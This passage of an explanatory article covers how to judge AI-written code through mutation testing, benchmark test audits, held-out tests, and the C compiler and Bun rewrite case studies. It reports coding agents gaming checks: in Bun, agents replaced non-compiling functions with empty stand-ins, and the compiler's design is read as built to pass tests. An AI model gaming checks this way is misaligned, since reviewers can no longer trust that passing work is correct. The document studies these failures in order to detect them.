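For a larger program, suppose a tool makes 50 mutants, of which 5 are equivalent and the tests detect 36. The mutation score is 36/45, or 80%. If the tester forgets to exclude the equivalent mutants, the score is 36/50, or 72%. If the tester assumes that every undetected mutant is equivalent, it is 36/36, or 100%.

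The nine missed mutants are more useful than the score, because each one points to behaviour that no test checks. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that a missed mutant may even be the correct program. Suppose the pay agreement grants overtime only to people who work more than 41 hours a week, but pays them overtime for every hour above 40. Then the original code is wrong and the third mutant is right. A reviewer who looks up the rule will discover this, but one who only asks a model to write a test that detects the mutant will get a test that fails when someone fixes the code.

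A high mutation score doesn't show that the expected results are right. A test that expects the wrong answer 100000000 from the faulty `integer_sqrt` function would still detect many mutants. Tests with the inputs 15 and 16 also detect many simple changes to the function, such as adding 1 to the result or rounding instead of cutting off the fraction, but they miss the rounding fault it already has.

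Mutation testing also cannot measure how well a suite exposes a fault that is already in the code. It starts from tests that pass, so a tester must first remove any that fail. Zhao and colleagues note that these are the tests that exposed the fault.

### Equivalent mutants and the cost of testing

No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same, so some equivalent mutants always need human judgement. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report that 10% to 15% of mutants are usually equivalent when tools create them by fixed rules. To avoid judging mutants by hand, Inozemtseva and Holmes counted a mutant as equivalent if the program's full test suite missed it. For Apache POI, 35% of mutants were counted this way. Their count therefore excluded any real weaknesses in the full suite.

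The computation required and the difficulty of fitting mutation testing into developers' work are obstacles to its use in industry, and equivalent mutants are not the main obstacle, according to *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). If a suite takes two minutes, running it on 50 mutants takes 100 minutes, and a large program can have tens of thousands of mutants.

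### Whether mutants resemble real faults

A mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) found that mutant detection and real fault detection were related in the programs studied.

Papadakis and colleagues later found that much of this relationship disappeared when they compared suites of equal size. Size alone can create a correlation, because adding tests tends to catch more mutants and more real faults, even if the mutants don't resemble the faults. For AI-written suites, Zhao and colleagues found little sign that size explained the correlation, and mutation scores were useful for comparing models that had been given correct code.

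The disagreement matters less to a reviewer who studies the missed mutants than to one who relies on the score. If every test still passes after the overtime rate is changed, the suite has a gap, however rarely programmers make that mistake. But a score of 80% doesn't mean that the suite would detect 80% of real faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose a way to measure how well a set of mutants represents a given real fault.

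If one model writes the code, the tests and the mutants, it may overlook the same kind of mistake in all three. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) creates its mutants with fixed rules, so they don't depend on any model under test.

### Mutation testing at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, uses language models to create fewer but more relevant mutants. Its system ACH starts from a particular concern, such as privacy:

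1. A model reads a description of an earlier privacy fault and plants a similar one in a class of the current code.
2. ACH keeps the mutant only if it compiles and passes all the existing tests.
3. A model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If it isn't, a model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
5. ACH runs the test on both versions, and engineers review those that work.

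Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes in late 2024. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent to the original code, and generated 571 tests. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded almost half. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed for usefulness, but of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% relevant.

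The model that looks for equivalent mutants missed about half of them at first. In 93 of the 381 mutants that Foster and colleagues examined by hand, the model that plants faults had only added a comment about one. After ACH began removing such comments and discarding identical code, it found 96% of the equivalent mutants. Engineers don't have to look for the rest, because they see only tests that have already detected a mutant.

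ACH treats the current code as correct, so its tests guard against future mistakes and accept existing ones. Meta's newer system looks for faults in a change before it enters the main code. Its "catching" tests pass on the old version and fail on the new one. One method treats the change itself as a mutant and asks a model for a test that detects it. Another infers what the change is meant to do, plants faults that a programmer might introduce while making it, and writes tests that detect those faults. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, compared these methods with tests written without knowledge of the change:

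| How the model wrote the tests | Tests | Failed only on the new version | Changes with such a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the old version, with no particular target | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| For the old version, using ACH | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Treating the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Using the change's likely purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Most of these failures are false alarms, because a change is usually meant to alter what the program does. Automatic filters cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. Meta then asked 41 engineers whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a real problem, and four of those problems would have caused serious failures. The other engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss the report.

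Meta (2026) notes that nobody has to maintain these tests. But Becker and colleagues don't report how many faulty changes the system missed. The method also needs an earlier version whose behaviour was acceptable, which a completely new AI-written program doesn't have.

### What a run without failures shows

If a program fails on a share p of its inputs, N independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

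(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/N. With 10,000 inputs and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.0003, or one in 3,333. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

This is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *STADS* (2018), by the fuzzing researcher Marcel Böhme, cites Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next input fails as 1/(N + 2). The rule gives about one in 10,000 here, but assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before testing.

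The 3/N bound depends on two assumptions:

- The tester draws inputs with the same frequencies as in actual use.
- The oracle notices every failure.

If the oracle notices each failure with probability d, the rate of visible failures is d·p. A clean run then shows only that d·p is below 3/N, so p is below 3/(d·N):

| Failures that the oracle notices | Bound | With 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3/N | 1 in 3,333 |
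| Half | 6/N | 1 in 1,667 |
| One in ten | 30/N | 1 in 333 |
| None | None | None |

If the oracle detects half of the failures, testing 20,000 inputs restores the original bound. More inputs don't help with a kind of failure that the oracle never detects. If the only check on a payslip is that deductions and net pay add up to gross pay, even a million payslips that pass put no bound on how often the tax is wrong.

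The bound also applies only to the version that the tester ran. If a coding agent keeps rewriting a program until it passes a fixed set of 10,000 inputs, passing that set no longer supports the bound. The tester needs to draw new inputs that the agent has not seen.

### Rare, severe and deliberately chosen inputs

Testing `integer_sqrt` on ten thousand random numbers below 2⁶³ would almost certainly reveal no failure. The upper bound of one in 3,333 on the failure rate would be correct, since the actual rate for such inputs is one in 5.9 million. But if another program called the function only on numbers one below a random perfect square in the same range, the function would fail 97.8% of the time.

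A low failure rate can also hide serious harm. A company that issues 100,000 payslips a month could get 30 of them wrong and still be within the limit of one in 3,333. The bound is the same whether each mistake costs a cent or a million dollars. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million test inputs without a failure. For the aviation requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

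An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. None of the 243,246 real certificates in the frankencert study triggered the flaw in GnuTLS. If they had been a random sample of normal use, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about one in 81,000, yet an attacker needed to construct only one certificate to exploit the flaw.

### Estimating the chance of finding something new

Fuzzing researchers use what testing has found so far to estimate what more testing might find. *STADS* treats testing like a biologist's search for new species. Each input is an observation of a "species", which might be a path through the program.

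The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reaches a new path is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has reached. The estimate treats a randomly chosen one of the n inputs as if it were the next one, and the chance that no other input reached its path is f₁/n. If six paths were each reached by only one of 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 6/10,000, or 0.06%.

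For security testing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using Good–Turing to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed. The estimate assumes that the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's, so it does not cover someone who studies the code and constructs an input by hand.

Coverage-guided fuzzers complicate the estimate because their inputs are not independent. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later papers by Böhme and others on residual risk in this kind of fuzzing, how much code a fuzzer can reach and how coverage will grow.

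A path-based estimate also misses faults on paths that have already been tested. Every valid input to `integer_sqrt` follows the same path, so after two inputs the estimated chance of finding a new path is correctly zero, but the function still contains the fault. *Mutation Analysis* instead proposes measuring the faults that remain after fuzzing by the number of undetected mutants. That number also reflects wrong results that don't cause a crash, but it can only rank test suites. If one suite misses nine mutants of a program and another misses three, the first probably leaves more faults undetected, but the numbers don't show how many.

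## Grading generated code with benchmark test suites

AI developers measure a model's coding ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks. They run a test suite on each answer, and the model's score is the share of tasks whose answers pass. Tests can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Errors in the tests therefore mislead people about a model's ability and may also distort what it learns.

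A suite that is too weak accepts wrong code, and one that is too narrow rejects right code. These are the same missed faults and false alarms that any oracle can produce, but in a benchmark they push the score in opposite directions. Let s be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the chance that the tests accept a right answer, and b the chance that they accept a wrong one. Then

score = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

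Suppose the tests reject 10% of right answers and accept 10% of wrong ones:

| Answers that are right | Score | Passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% | 31% |

In the middle row, the two errors cancel out, so the score is exactly right even though one in ten passing answers is wrong. A passing answer from a weaker model is also less likely to be correct, because more of that model's answers are wrong to begin with.

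### EvalPlus and the HumanEval tests

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks. Each gives the first line of a function and a description, and the model writes the rest. It was among the most widely used coding benchmarks in 2023, although it had fewer than ten tests per task on average.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong answer could pass HumanEval's tests. One task asks for the elements that two lists share, in ascending order and without repetitions. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements, then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Python usually arranges a small set of whole numbers by their remainders after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in the right order. If the shared elements are 6, 8 and 1, the function returns 8, 1, 6. HumanEval's tests did not include such a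 case.

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to add tests automatically:

1. The researchers write conditions that valid inputs must meet, such as n > 0. They did this for 83 of the 164 tasks.
2. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing inputs, and proposes about 30 new ones per task.
3. A program mutates these inputs according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It discards any input that breaks the conditions.
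4. EvalPlus runs the model's answer and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and scores fell for almost every model. These are the results when each model gave one answer per task:

| Model | Original tests | With the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
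| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% |

About one in seven of GPT-4's accepted answers failed the new tests. Two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, also moved ahead of ChatGPT. The evidence for this new ranking is weaker than the evidence for the lower scores, because WizardCoder led ChatGPT by only two tasks. When Liu and colleagues instead sampled many random answers from each model, ChatGPT scored 62.5% on the extended tests and WizardCoder scored 54.5%.

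The reference solutions also contained faults. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions, compared them with the originals, and found 18 defects, equivalent to 11% of the tasks. Five solutions mishandled special cases such as an empty list, ten had faulty logic, and three were too slow. One was meant to reject invalid dates. For the months with 30 days, its check had this form:

```python
if month in thirty_day_months and day < 1 or day > 30:
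    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true for any day above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed this fault. If the researchers had added such dates but kept the old reference, every correct program would have failed the new tests because the expected outputs would have been wrong.

Researchers still use the extended benchmark. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026), for example, evaluates code with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar extension of another set of short Python tasks.

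### Wrong patches that SWE-bench accepted

SWE-bench uses larger tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the description of a real issue and the code from before the developers fixed it, then writes a patch (a set of code changes). The benchmark runs tests from the developers' fix, which the agent doesn't see. The patch should make the tests that failed on the old code pass, without breaking those that already passed.

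In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that 93 software developers had helped screen for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written for these tasks and the benchmark had accepted.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. Wang and colleagues started by running all the projects' existing tests, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed.

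They then developed PatchDiff, which searches for tests that distinguish an agent's patch from the developers' patch:

1. It finds functions that use the changed code and that existing tests call directly.
2. It shows a language model both patches and one of these functions, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. It runs each such test 20 times with each patch and discards those with unreliable results.

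PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the patches (29.6%). A difference is not necessarily a fault, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point in SymPy raised an error that wrongly described its coordinates as imaginary. The agent's patch disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the false error but also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary. PatchDiff's test checked that creating such a point raised an error.

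An undecided case involved saving and reloading a figure in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After reloading, the canvas on which the figure is drawn was still accessible in the developers' version but not in the agent's. The issue didn't specify whether the canvas should be accessible.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and that these patches raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. They counted every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Better tests alone can't narrow that range, because somebody first has to decide what the software should do.

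### Adding tests for every agent

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch at a time, whereas *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds tests that a benchmark can apply to all agents. A language model reads the issue, the existing tests and the project's code, chooses where new tests belong, and writes them. UTBoost runs these tests on the developers' patch and on the patches that SWE-bench accepted. If the results differ, two of the researchers examine the test and the patches.

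One task required Seaborn, a library for statistical charts, to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test had values missing from both x and y. A new test had them missing only from x, and an accepted patch stopped with an error.

Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench sometimes misread its own results. It extracts the names of passed tests from a printed log, and if an entry ran over two lines, it could record part of a comment as the test's name. Errors of this kind affected more than half of the tasks. The corrections covered Verified and SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 tasks:

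| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 | 26 |
| Accepted patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong patches that the new tests revealed | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |
| Wrong patches that correcting the log reader revealed | 64 | 79 |
| Total, counting each patch once | 176 | 169 |

The percentages apply only to tasks already known to have insufficient tests. Judging by the scores on the Lite leaderboard, the 176 wrong patches were about 5% of all the patches the leaderboard had accepted.

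That is less than half of Wang and colleagues' estimate, but the two studies covered different agents and looked for faults differently. PatchDiff tailored its tests to each patch, and Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' remaining tests. Both methods can miss faults, so neither figure is an upper limit.

Even small corrections changed the rankings. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent from Amazon had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but after the corrections both scored 53.6%. The corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on SWE-bench Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified.

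### Right answers that the tests reject

Both studies examined only accepted patches, so they could not find correct patches that the tests had rejected. OpenAI looked for these in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

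At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| The tests require behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | The developers fixed three issues together, but the description covers only one |
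| Other flaws | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, and a flawed test is one reason for a model to fail. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362 in this way. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find weak tests, because a task with weak tests usually looks solved.

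GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized this parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes or task descriptions. A pass may therefore show that a model has memorized the developers' solution, even when the code is right.

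OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task separately from the agents, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were classified as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken overall.

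This audit covered both weak tests and tests that reject reasonable solutions. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The difference suggests that AI reviewers may be less likely to notice missing tests than tests that reject a reasonable solution.

A model can score above 70% even with 30% of the tasks broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. If 249 are broken, at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests, lucky guesses and remembered fixes could all explain such passes.

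OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models fail because of bad tests. But the February audit includes examples that others can check, and the July audit cast doubt on high scores as well as low ones.

### Building a stronger suite

A benchmark's developers can measure both kinds of error by running the tests on programs whose quality they already know. Liang and colleagues, who studied test writing by small language models, calculate two shares:

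fidelity = accepted programs that pass / all accepted programs

detection = faulty programs that fail / all faulty programs.

High detection means nothing without high fidelity, because a test that always fails detects every faulty program.

The developers of a benchmark could build a suite as follows:

1. Write down which inputs are valid, what the program must do with them, and any names that the tests will use.
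2. Collect examples from the specification, and generate further inputs with language models, mutation and random generators.
3. Calculate the expected outputs with at least two separately written reference solutions, and investigate every disagreement.
4. Run right solutions that work in different ways. If a test rejects one of them, check whether the task really requires what the test demands.
5. Run wrong solutions. If one passes, add a test that exposes it.
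6. Keep some tests back.

Step 4 would have caught the test that required `get_annotation`, because a programmer who read only the description would probably have chosen another name or written no separate function.

EvalPlus provides good evidence for step 5. To make grading faster, Liu and colleagues looked for small sets of tests that would work almost as well as the full collection. They kept HumanEval's original tests and added only enough to preserve a particular ability of the full collection. For GPT-4, the results were:

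| What the smaller set preserves | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Detection of artificial faults (mutants) | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Detection of other models' wrong answers | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| The full collection | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Selecting tests that catch other models' wrong answers added only about four tests per task but accounted for most of the drop in GPT-4's score. Selecting tests by code coverage lowered the score much less. The selection didn't use GPT-4's own wrong answers, so the result suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes. Incorrect code from a new model might still pass these tests if its mistakes are unusual.

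The faulty programs used to select tests should not also be used to evaluate those tests. Liang and colleagues split the faulty programs for each problem into two groups. They selected tests that detected one group and measured how well those tests detected the other, then swapped the groups and repeated the process.

Even careful selection can't make up for relying on a single reference solution. That reliance explained most of the gain that Liang and colleagues first measured from mutating test inputs. After they removed the tests on which accepted solutions disagreed, asking the models for more tests beat mutation by 6 to 19 percentage points with the same total number of candidates, across both models and two sets of problems.

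### Test suites as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, tests determine which attempts a model learns to repeat. Tests that are too weak reward wrong programs, and tests that are too narrow deny the reward to correct programs unless they happen to match the hidden details.

Weak tests matter most when a model still fails often. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at a task and 20 are right. With the error rates assumed at the start of this section, 18 right attempts and 8 wrong ones pass the tests and are rewarded, so 31% of the rewards go to wrong programs. If better tests accept only 1% of wrong attempts, that share falls to about 4%. Rejecting fewer right attempts would reduce it much less.

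A developer who lacks tests may want a language model to write them. An experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that tests from small models should not be used directly. They asked two such models for up to three tests per problem on a set of 114 problems. The accepted solutions confirmed every test in only 2.5% of one model's replies and 5.1% of the other's. They conclude that even the better model's expected outputs were too unreliable to serve as a reward. They did not use the tests to train a model, so the experiment measures the quality of the reward but not its effect on training.

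### Held-out tests

Optimising a program or a model against visible tests makes passing them weaker evidence that the code is right. Held-out tests, which are hidden from the person or model writing the code, avoid this problem as long as their results don't guide later versions.

Before language models wrote most patches, research on automatic program repair showed that a patch can pass a test suite and still be wrong. Repair tools searched for changes that would make a given test suite pass. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Matias Martinez and others, who inspected 84 passing patches and found that only 11 were correct. In another study, most of the passing patches amounted to deleting the functionality that the tests had shown to be faulty. Edward Smith and others found that a separate suite, hidden from the repair tool, helped expose such patches.

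*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to larger programs. Its 22 tasks include writing a SAT solver and a parser for web pages from the published specification. Each takes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of MoonBit, a new language with little existing code for a model to reproduce from its training data. The agent sees only 10% of the tests. The researchers took tests from specifications and reference materials, added edge cases from generators and language models, and checked by hand that the expected results followed the specification.

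An agent solves a task only if its program passes every hidden test. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex 17, and Claude Opus 4.6 15. On the eight hardest tasks, the best model depends on how the score is calculated:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average share of tests passed per task | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 91.2% | 84.4% |
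| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 81.1% | 93.5% |

The last column favours Opus because more than half of the tests belong to the web-page parser, and Opus was the only one of the three to pass them all. Opus failed all 653 tests of a parser for Python, which lowers its average per task considerably, but those tests are only 4% of the total.

A program can pass nearly all its tests and still be unusable. GPT-5.2-Codex's SAT solver passed 4,305 of 4,312 tests. The solver might still be useful if the other seven were timeouts, but if it wrongly reported that formulas had no solution, nobody could rely on its "no solution" answers without a proof.

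The hidden tests in SWE-AGI are only partly held out, because the agent learns after each submission whether they passed and can revise its program and submit again. A final set of tests that gives no feedback would provide stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues also combine visible and hidden tests in their pass rates, so the results don't show whether agents did better on the tests they could see.

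### How to read a reported pass rate

Someone choosing a model or agent can check a published score in six steps:

1. Find out what the score counts. It may be the share of tasks solved or the share of tests passed, and it may allow one attempt or many. On the extended HumanEval tests, StarCoder solved 27.8% of tasks with one attempt, but 75.4% if any of 100 attempts could count. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right.
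2. Find out where the expected results came from, and whether anyone checked the reference solutions.
3. Look for an audit of accepted answers, which can reveal weak tests, and an audit of rejected answers, which can reveal narrow ones.
4. Ask whether the model could have seen the tests, received feedback from them, or learned the original solutions in training.
5. Convert small differences into numbers of tasks, and compare them with the number of known errors.
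6. Compare the benchmark's tasks with the intended work.

If two models score 80% and 78% on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, they differ by about 15 tasks. OpenAI's reviewers classified at least 200 of the tasks as broken, so the gap is weak evidence that one model is better. The expected results come from tests that developers wrote for their own changes, and the original solutions may be in the training data. The scores are even weaker evidence for someone choosing a model to write a payroll program, because fixing and extending existing projects is different work from turning a pay agreement into code. That person would learn more from a few private tasks with hand-checked payslips.

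## Accepting large AI-written programs and rewrites

A benchmark score measures a model's average performance, but a reviewer has to accept or reject a particular program. A program written by AI agents may contain more code than anyone will read. In 2026, developers published detailed accounts of two such programs, a C compiler and a new version of the JavaScript tool Bun. In both cases, the decision whether to accept the program was based mainly on tests. The benchmark ProgramBench has 200 similar tasks, with tests that the agents never see.

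### Anthropic's C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. They took two weeks, had no internet access, and cost just under $20,000. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and on how they reported results. He explains that an agent works on whatever problem the tests define, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong one.

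The agents began with existing compiler test suites, each agent picking a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. They could not split up the work this way for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was a single job. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

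Carlini got them working separately again with the help of GCC. The kernel has many source files, and a different compiler can handle each one:

1. Compile a few randomly chosen files with the new compiler and all the others with GCC.
2. If the kernel works, look for faults in a different selection.
3. If it doesn't, recompile some of the chosen files with GCC and try again, until only the faulty file is left.

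If one file in 1,000 is faulty, halving the number of suspect files with each build finds it in about ten builds. Each build passes or fails on whether the kernel works, and GCC is used to locate the fault.

Some failures occurred only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and halving cannot find those. Carlini used delta debugging instead. Here is how it would find a faulty pair, files 3 and 6, among eight:

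| Files compiled with the new compiler | Kernel | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Fails | There is a fault |
| 1 to 4 | Works | |
| 5 to 8 | Works | Neither half fails alone |
| 3 to 8 | Fails | Files 1 and 2 don't matter |
| 3 to 6 | Fails | Files 7 and 8 don't matter |
| 3, 5 and 6 | Fails | File 4 doesn't matter |
| 3 and 6 | Fails | File 5 doesn't matter |

Memory use could cause such a pair. If the new compiler's code needs more memory than GCC's, one file may stay within a limit that two files together exceed.

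Running the compiled kernel is a demanding test of the new compiler, but it covers only the code that executes. If the compiler mistranslates the driver for a device the test machine doesn't have, the kernel still starts normally.

The finished compiler built a bootable kernel for three families of processor, and it compiled other large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg. It passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC. Carlini also lists what it could not do:

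- On x86 processors, the kernel starts in an old 16-bit mode with a limit of 32 KB. The new compiler's code for this stage took over 60 KB, so it calls GCC instead.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable. The demonstration used GCC's.
- It failed to build some projects.
- Its fully optimised code was less efficient than GCC's code with no optimisation.
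- New features and bug fixes frequently broke something that had worked before.

Because of the first two limitations, a successful build could have depended partly on GCC. Anyone accepting a replacement for an existing program should run the final tests on a machine where the old program is not installed.

Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, which he considered remarkable. But several design choices looked to him like ways to pass the tests rather than general solutions. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suites, and he thought its public list of bugs confirmed this.

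This is one expert's reading of the code, not a measurement, but it fits how the agents worked. They revised the compiler until it passed known tests, so the 99% result is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar programs. Random programs from a generator such as Csmith would test that more fairly.

Lattner also believes that the model learned from the source code of GCC and LLVM and in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. If he is right, GCC is a less independent reference than it seems, and comparing the new compiler with GCC would miss any fault inherited from GCC.

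The $20,000 price does not include Carlini's own time. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* pointed out that an engineer still had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all 16 agents got stuck.

### The rewrite of Bun

Bun runs, packages and tests programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Its developers wrote it mostly in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and had to keep fixing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the cost at around $165,000, with about 64 agents working at the peak. His account is not neutral, because Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025,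 employs him and made the model he used, an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner asked for a close translation and left improvements for later. After a trial on three files, the agents translated each Zig file into a matching Rust file. At least two other agents reviewed every change. They did not see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

Bun's existing test suite served as the oracle. It is written in TypeScript, so it runs on both the old and the new version. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed that the tests were running before he merged the new code. He had reason to check, because when he had told the agents to get the code to compile, they had replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins.

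On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the rewrite. By July he knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. He says that all 19 have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes four:

| What went wrong in translation | What users saw | What would have exposed it |
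|---|---|---|
| Rust drops a certain kind of check from release builds, and this check also did necessary work | Some web pages broke when they reloaded during development | Testing the release build as well as the debug build |
| The old code ignored a leftover byte, and the new code stopped | Bun crashed while reading certain text | Text in the UTF-16 format with an odd number of bytes |
| An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old code had 2,048 | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272 | A very large project |
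| The new code looked for colour markers after inserting a name into the text, not before | The name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | Comparing what the two versions print |

A million checks missed these faults because each check covers something a developer once thought of. In all four cases the old and new versions visibly differed, so running both on the same inputs could have exposed the faults without anyone predicting the right result, if the inputs included a large enough project or an odd number of bytes.

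### Requiring identical output

The AI-written port of the ocean model FESOM2 met a stricter standard, which required its C++ version to match the C version bit for bit. With that standard, nobody has to choose a tolerance or decide which outputs to check. The agent also had to quote the original line of code behind every constant, a rule that would probably have caught Bun's placeholder of 64.

Much of Bun could not meet such a standard, because the order of network events varies from run to run. But Bun also combines a project's source files into a smaller set of files. A tester could run both versions on thousands of public projects and compare the resulting files byte by byte.

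A translation that produces identical output also keeps the original's faults. The Bun translation copied a mistake that let the program write just past the end of a list. Hardly anyone could have triggered the mistake in the old version, but the placeholder lowered the limit so far that real projects did, and the Rust version then stopped with an error.

### What came to light after the merge

Sumner merged the rewrite before he was ready to release it. His team then began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

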